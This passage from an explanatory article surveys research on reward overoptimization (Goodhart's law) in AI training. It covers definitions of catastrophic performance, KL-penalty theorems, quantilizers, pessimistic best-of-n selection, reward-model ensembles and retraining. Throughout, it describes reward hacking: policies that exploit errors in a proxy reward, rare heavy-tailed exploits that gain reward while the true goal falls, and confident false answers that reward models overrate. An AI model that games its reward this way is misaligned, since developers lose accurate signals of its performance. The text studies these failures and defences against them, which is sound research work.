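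These results show that catastrophic measures exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. In a companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), Cross concedes that the spike is "not particularly natural". Estimating how likely such a measure is requires a prior over measures. The obvious prior favours simple measures, but simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe them, so changing the language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small. Marklund and colleagues' theorem does cover average performance, but it assumes a prior with unrelated values.

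### A second definition of catastrophe

Later in 2026, Marklund and colleagues replaced both of their reference points. They now consider the second one problematic, because what an agent would achieve with an unrelated objective depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They also reject the performance of random actions as a reference point, since its meaning varies between environments. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose these instead:

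- *Baseline value* is the average G if nobody deploys the agent.
- *Orthogonal value* is the average G of a random course of events that is independent of G and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program.

Performance is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

average G ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal).

A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the baseline, so its η is close to 0. An η of 1 means the agent has undone all the benefits of past and continuing human activity.

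The paper calculates the values for a marker on a 48-by-48 grid, where G is high near one square and low near another. People have already moved the marker towards the good square and would keep doing so. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, so an average of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

The paper also considers the building game Minecraft, because losing progress on a grid isn't a catastrophe in any ordinary sense. A designer who is afraid of spiders has spent a long time on a city, and the worst outcome for them would be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. In the programming language Python, 12 symbols are enough to describe picking every block at random in a world of a billion blocks. A program that short almost certainly can't describe a beautiful city or the spider buildings.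 The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case, which fits the usual worry about an AI that is indifferent to people rather than malicious.

The old bound fits the new definition fairly well. If the values of all outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, any outcome chosen without regard to G has the same average value, so the old lower reference point equals the orthogonal value. With a baseline of 0.9 and an orthogonal value of 0.01, the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an η of about 0.45.

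Both definitions use averages over the designer's uncertainty, which can hide a serious risk. Suppose, on the grid's scale, that an agent has a 90% chance of raising the value from 7.8 to 10 and a 10% chance of reducing it to 0. The average is 9.0, so the agent's performance counts as neither harmful nor catastrophic, even though most people would object to a 10% chance of losing everything.

### The right limit on capability

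The March paper also claims that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and yields value, which it calls Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a reference policy that chooses evenly among the best uninformed policies, then uses exponential tilting to favour those with a higher expected M. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, some M containing no more than that amount raises average G above the uninformed level at some positive optimization pressure. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in G.

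The proof takes M to be a small multiple of G plus independent noise. At zero pressure, average G rises with pressure at a rate proportional to the variance of G among the reference policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure must raise average G.

The theorem proves only that a helpful M exists. If M and G have a negative covariance under the reference policy, average G falls from the start. Even a helpful M could produce only a tiny gain, so the abstract's claim of "valuable outcomes" is stronger than the proof supports.

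An example shows how the gain can come before the harm. Suppose 90% of policies do nothing (M = 0, G = 0), 9.99% are useful (M = 1, G = 1), and 0.01% exploit the measure (M = 2, G = −1).

| Optimization pressure β | Average M | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 1.52 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.96 | −0.91 |

The best pressure in this example is about 4. It would be higher if the exploits were a hundred times rarer, but the designer would need to know how rare they were to choose the best pressure, and the theorem provides no way to find that out.

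## Limiting optimization and correcting the measure

Developers can respond to an imperfect measure by applying less optimization pressure or by making the measure more accurate on the outputs that pressure leads to. In the example with idle, useful and exploiting policies, lowering β from 10 to 4 raises the average goal value from −0.91 to 0.78. Scoring the exploits at their true value of −1 would raise it to almost 1 even at β = 10. A developer needs some idea of how much pressure is too much in order to limit it well, and someone has to find the measure's errors before correcting them.

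### What a KL penalty can prevent

The usual way to limit optimization of a language model is a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove four theorems about it. By Theorem 1, if scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from that policy is arbitrarily small.

To construct it, choose a high threshold t and rescale the probabilities so that scores above t have a total probability of c/t. Those scores all exceed t, so they add at least c to the average. The KL is at most about

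(c/t) × log(1/P(score > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises. The table applies this with c = 10 to scores that exceed x with probability 1/x³ and average 1.5 before the change.

| Threshold t | Old chance of exceeding t | New chance | Average score | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
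| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, only one output in 100,000 comes from the extreme tail, yet the average score is 11 times what it was.

Theorem 2 covers the case of light tails. In that case, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If scores are normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise the average by at most about 0.02 standard deviations.

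Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A model writes one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Some policy can produce any probability distribution over finished texts, by giving each next token the probability it has among the texts that begin the same way. If errors make the reward heavy-tailed while the goal is light-tailed, there are policies with very large rewards, almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, and an average goal value no better than the reference policy's.

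Theorem 4 is the favourable case. If the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the best policy's average goal grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence matters because e^(β(G + error)) equals e^(βG) × e^(β × error), so tilting by M changes the distribution of G exactly as tilting by G alone would. (This requires e^(β × error) to have a finite average, which is true at every β for normal error but not for exponential error.)

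The heavy-tail theorems prove that bad policies exist but don't show that training finds them. Reinforcement learning improves a policy using outputs the policy has produced. It would practically never produce an output with a probability of one in 10^18, but a long training run could produce one with a probability of one in a million. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL will more often grow together, which could let performance on the goal improve too. They are more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed target. Once rare exploits supply most of the reward, the policy can gain more reward by giving up quality and using the KL for worse exploits. They support this concern with a toy model, not a theorem.

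Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. Researchers who train systems on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can introduce its own error. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Experiments give another reason for doubt. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping training early would. At the same KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score, so their error was larger. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, and this seemed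 to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they didn't know why.

### Quantilizers

Theorem 1 applies to harm as well as to scores. If the reference policy causes rare disasters whose harm is heavy-tailed, another policy can have almost no KL divergence from it and an enormous expected harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that rules this out. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2015). Taylor's example of the danger is a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

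A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions of a competent employee. It ranks them by M and picks at random from the top fraction q. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and h(a) its harm, which is zero or more. An action in the top fraction now has probability p(a)/q, and every other action has probability zero. Therefore

expected harm = Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a), over the top fraction only,

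which is at most 1/q times the sum of p(a) × h(a) over all actions. That sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

For the top 1%, expected harm is thus at most 100 times the trusted level. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action is in the top 1%. If the employee causes a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. The designer needn't know which actions are harmful or why their M scores are too high. But if the employee causes a disaster once in 200 actions, the limit is 50%, which offers little protection. Whether the chance of extreme behaviour is minuscule, as *Explained simply quantilizers* describes it, depends on the trusted distribution.

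No other policy that guarantees at most 100 times the trusted harm gets a higher average M than the quantilizer. The harm could be concentrated in any single action, so a policy with this guarantee can't make any action more than 100 times as likely. To get the highest average M within that limit, it makes the highest-scoring actions 100 times as likely until their probabilities add up to 1, which happens at the top 1%. Best-of-100 has the same limit of 100, but with normal scores it averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

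*When to use quantilization* explains why people might trust their own actions as a starting point. Someone who writes a measure may forget to penalize some failures, but will probably remember to penalize the mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is reasonable for familiar mistakes but less so for slow or hidden harms.

The guarantee weakens over a series of decisions. If a system picks from the top 1% at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely. Choosing from the top 1% of complete plans instead keeps the factor at 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions in Markov decision processes and gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time.

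A computer must also be able to sample from the trusted distribution. A language model trained on human text is an obvious candidate, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this may not help much. If people take some harmful action once in a million times but the model takes it once in 10,000, the upper limit on its probability when choosing from the top 1% rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The benefit is also small, because choosing from the top 1% provides only 6.6 bits of optimization. It takes about 100 samples per action, and the same computing power might achieve more if used to train a larger model for longer.

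### Pessimistic selection

A quantilizer treats every action in its top fraction alike. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose a graded version for language models. They first show how best-of-n goes wrong.

Let ε be the typical size of the reward model's error on the reference policy's outputs (the square root of the average squared error). For a new policy, a standard inequality limits the average size of the error to

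ε × √(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the measure of distance that appeared with correlated proxies. For best-of-n with no tied scores, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error is at most 0.07 at n = 100 but could be as large as 0.71 at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss really does grow at about this rate, with the square root of n. A small n has a different cost, because the samples may not include a good answer. Since n controls both the search for good answers and the exposure to errors, best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result at every n.

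Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates the two. It multiplies the reference probability of each output y by

max(0, (M(y) − m₀)/τ),

where τ sets the degree of caution and the cutoff m₀ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability therefore rises in a straight line with its score, instead of exponentially as under tilting. The algorithm draws n samples to estimate m₀, then goes through samples one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to this factor, and returns the first one it accepts.

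Suppose reference scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and τ is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, so only the top fifth of outputs can appear, and even the best are only ten times as likely as before. The average score is 0.93, about the same as for best-of-14. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of m₀ more accurate and acceptance more likely, but it does not change the factor of ten. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed τ, performance never falls below a certain level however large n becomes, though it can still decline if it starts above that level. With the ideal τ, the loss is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. However, the ideal τ depends on ε and on how well the reference policy covers good answers, which developers may not know.

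In the experiments, the goal was a correct answer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. "Best" means best-of-8,192, and "cautious" means the new method. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry, and MATH contains harder mathematics.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K: best | GSM8K: cautious | MMLU: best | MMLU: cautious | MATH: best | MATH: cautious |
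|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The cautious method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest gain was with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-8,192 was worse than a single answer. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best τ but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. At least on these tasks, the quality of the measure mattered much more than the selection rule, since the cautious method never added more than 7 points in this table and a change of reward model added up to 38.

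### Tuning the number of samples

A simpler option is to keep best-of-n and choose n well. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, provide an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. The developer collects outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, then converts the proxy scores to percentiles. If r(u) is the average goal at percentile u, best-of-n achieves an average goal of

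∫ r(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to 1.

HedgeTune finds the n at which this stops rising. It can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(βM). The choice is random when β is zero and becomes ordinary best-of-n when β is very large. Another variant, *best-of-Poisson*, draws a random number of outputs each time. When scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of exponential tilting at the same average score.

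The method relies on a theorem that the average goal has at most one turning point as n rises. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative goal, which is too general. For example, if r(u) = u − 0.5u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰, the best-of-n average is 0.68 at n = 7, falls to 0.63 at n = 57 and rises towards 0.70 for very large n. The claim holds for best-of-n if r(u) itself has at most one turning point. Otherwise, a developer who finds one peak should check for a higher one.

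In one test, the proxy matched the true score on most of 60,000 answers to a single prompt but ranked the top few percent in reverse. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Khalaf and colleagues then trained small reward models on a gold model's choices, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak when the gold score rose and then fell as optimization increased, but the best setting was no optimization when the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout.

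Choosing n this way requires a set of true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge, but then any errors in that model affect the choice of n.

### Combining reward models

The remaining methods try to correct the measure. One is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Averaging the scores reduces mistakes that differ between models, just as averaging repeated measurements reduces noise, but it does not remove mistakes the models share.

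Suppose the goal and each model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and half of the error variance comes from mistakes that all the models share. Averaging five models reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and averaging more models cannot reduce it below 0.5.

| Scoring method | Error variance | Average goal of the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 2.29 |
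| Five models, half the error shared | 0.6 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited models, half the error shared | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Five models, no shared error | 0.2 | 2.96 |

A more cautious rule is to use the lowest score any model gives. If one model overrates an answer by 10 points and four rate it correctly, the average is still 2 points too high, but the lowest score is correct. If all five overrate it by 10, neither rule helps. Such shared errors are likely, as they are between gold models and their proxies. Optimization pressure favors answers that exploit them, because the ensemble reduces the reward for exploiting other errors. *Helping or Herding?* concludes that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

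### Retraining on fresh feedback

Developers can also stop partway, have people rate the new policy's outputs and train a new reward model on those ratings. This helps most with errors on outputs that the old training data didn't cover. In the earlier example, a developer rated answers of 100 to 300 words and fitted a line that rewarded length without limit, although the best length was 500 words. If the policy now writes answers of 400, 500 and 600 words, their true values are 24, 25 and 24. A line fitted to those points is flat, so longer answers no longer get a higher reward.

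Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula, G = d × (α − β log d), where d is the square root of KL. Suppose a developer covers the same total d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. Each round gains (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), and adding up k rounds gives

G = d × (α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain is β × d × log k. With made-up values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, the total gain is 3.1 for one round, 5.2 for two and 7.3 for four.

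This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because it implies that k rounds can reach a peak k times as high. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, but left the question of when to later work.

The α part doesn't change, because k rounds of α × d/k still add up to α × d. Gao and colleagues link that part to plain selection on noise. Suppose half of every apparent gain is luck. One round with an apparent gain of 4 delivers a real gain of 2, and two rounds with apparent gains of 2 deliver 1 each, for the same total. Switching to a new reward model that is equally noisy doesn't change the proportion of lucky picks. Less noisy ratings would reduce that proportion. With equally noisy scores, Bayesian shrinkage would correct only the forecast.

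Fresh feedback can also introduce or preserve errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), describes how policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can settle on shared blind spots. If raters prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, every new reward model will learn the same preference, and the policy will get better at sounding confident. Wahi reports that corrupted labels once led an automatic prompt optimizer to delete correct rules about compliance. Wahi therefore distinguishes optimizing against a fixed evaluator from optimizing against one that developers keep repairing, and warns that a defence for one may not work for the other.

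### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point beforehand

Most of these methods work best if the developer knows roughly where the goal will start to fall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know this in advance, because the outcome depends on the tail of the error, which is unknowable unless G can be written down as a mathematical function, and nobody can do that. The paper considers harm a plausible default for general-purpose systems because their measures leave out so much of what people want. It concludes that developers need to limit optimization, and suggests stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

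A developer with no formula for G can still know something about the error's tail. People can judge an answer without a formula, and HedgeTune needs only a sample of such judgements. The other methods for choosing a stopping point also require some information about G. The geometric stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between M and G, the guarantee for correlated proxies requires their correlation, and the data-dependent KL budget requires a measure of how much of the data is relevant to each prompt. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula also predicted gold scores well beyond the data they had used to choose it. So a developer with true scores can sometimes predict the curve, although the proxy score alone cannot reveal its peak.

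The argument is much stronger when errors are rare. The earlier reward model is exact except for one persuasive false answer in 10,000 outputs, which it scores at 5 instead of −5. If true scores are normally distributed, best-of-n gives the highest average true score at an n of about 400. But a sample of 1,000 ordinary outputs with true scores will probably contain no false answer, in which case HedgeTune would find no peak. At n = 10,000, the developer would get false answers 63% of the time and an average true score of about −1.7.

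Raters need to check about 30,000 ordinary outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a false answer. At n = 1,000, nearly 10% of the winners are false, so 30 ratings of winners give the same chance. Ratings are therefore far more informative on the outputs that optimization selects, provided the raters aren't fooled too. But the developer has to apply the optimization pressure before collecting these ratings, which is safe if someone checks the answers before anyone uses them, but not for an agent whose first bad action could be irreversible.

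Even a developer who checks the winning samples learns only the average result across prompts. Huang and colleagues say it may be impossible to know how many samples it takes to cause harm on a given prompt. A developer who doesn't know when performance on the goal starts to fall also can't tell how early to stop to leave a safety margin.

A quantilizer's limit on harm holds wherever the peak is, but its designer must know how much harm the trusted distribution does. To be 95% confident that the distribution's disaster rate is below one in a million, the designer would have to observe about three million actions from it without a disaster.
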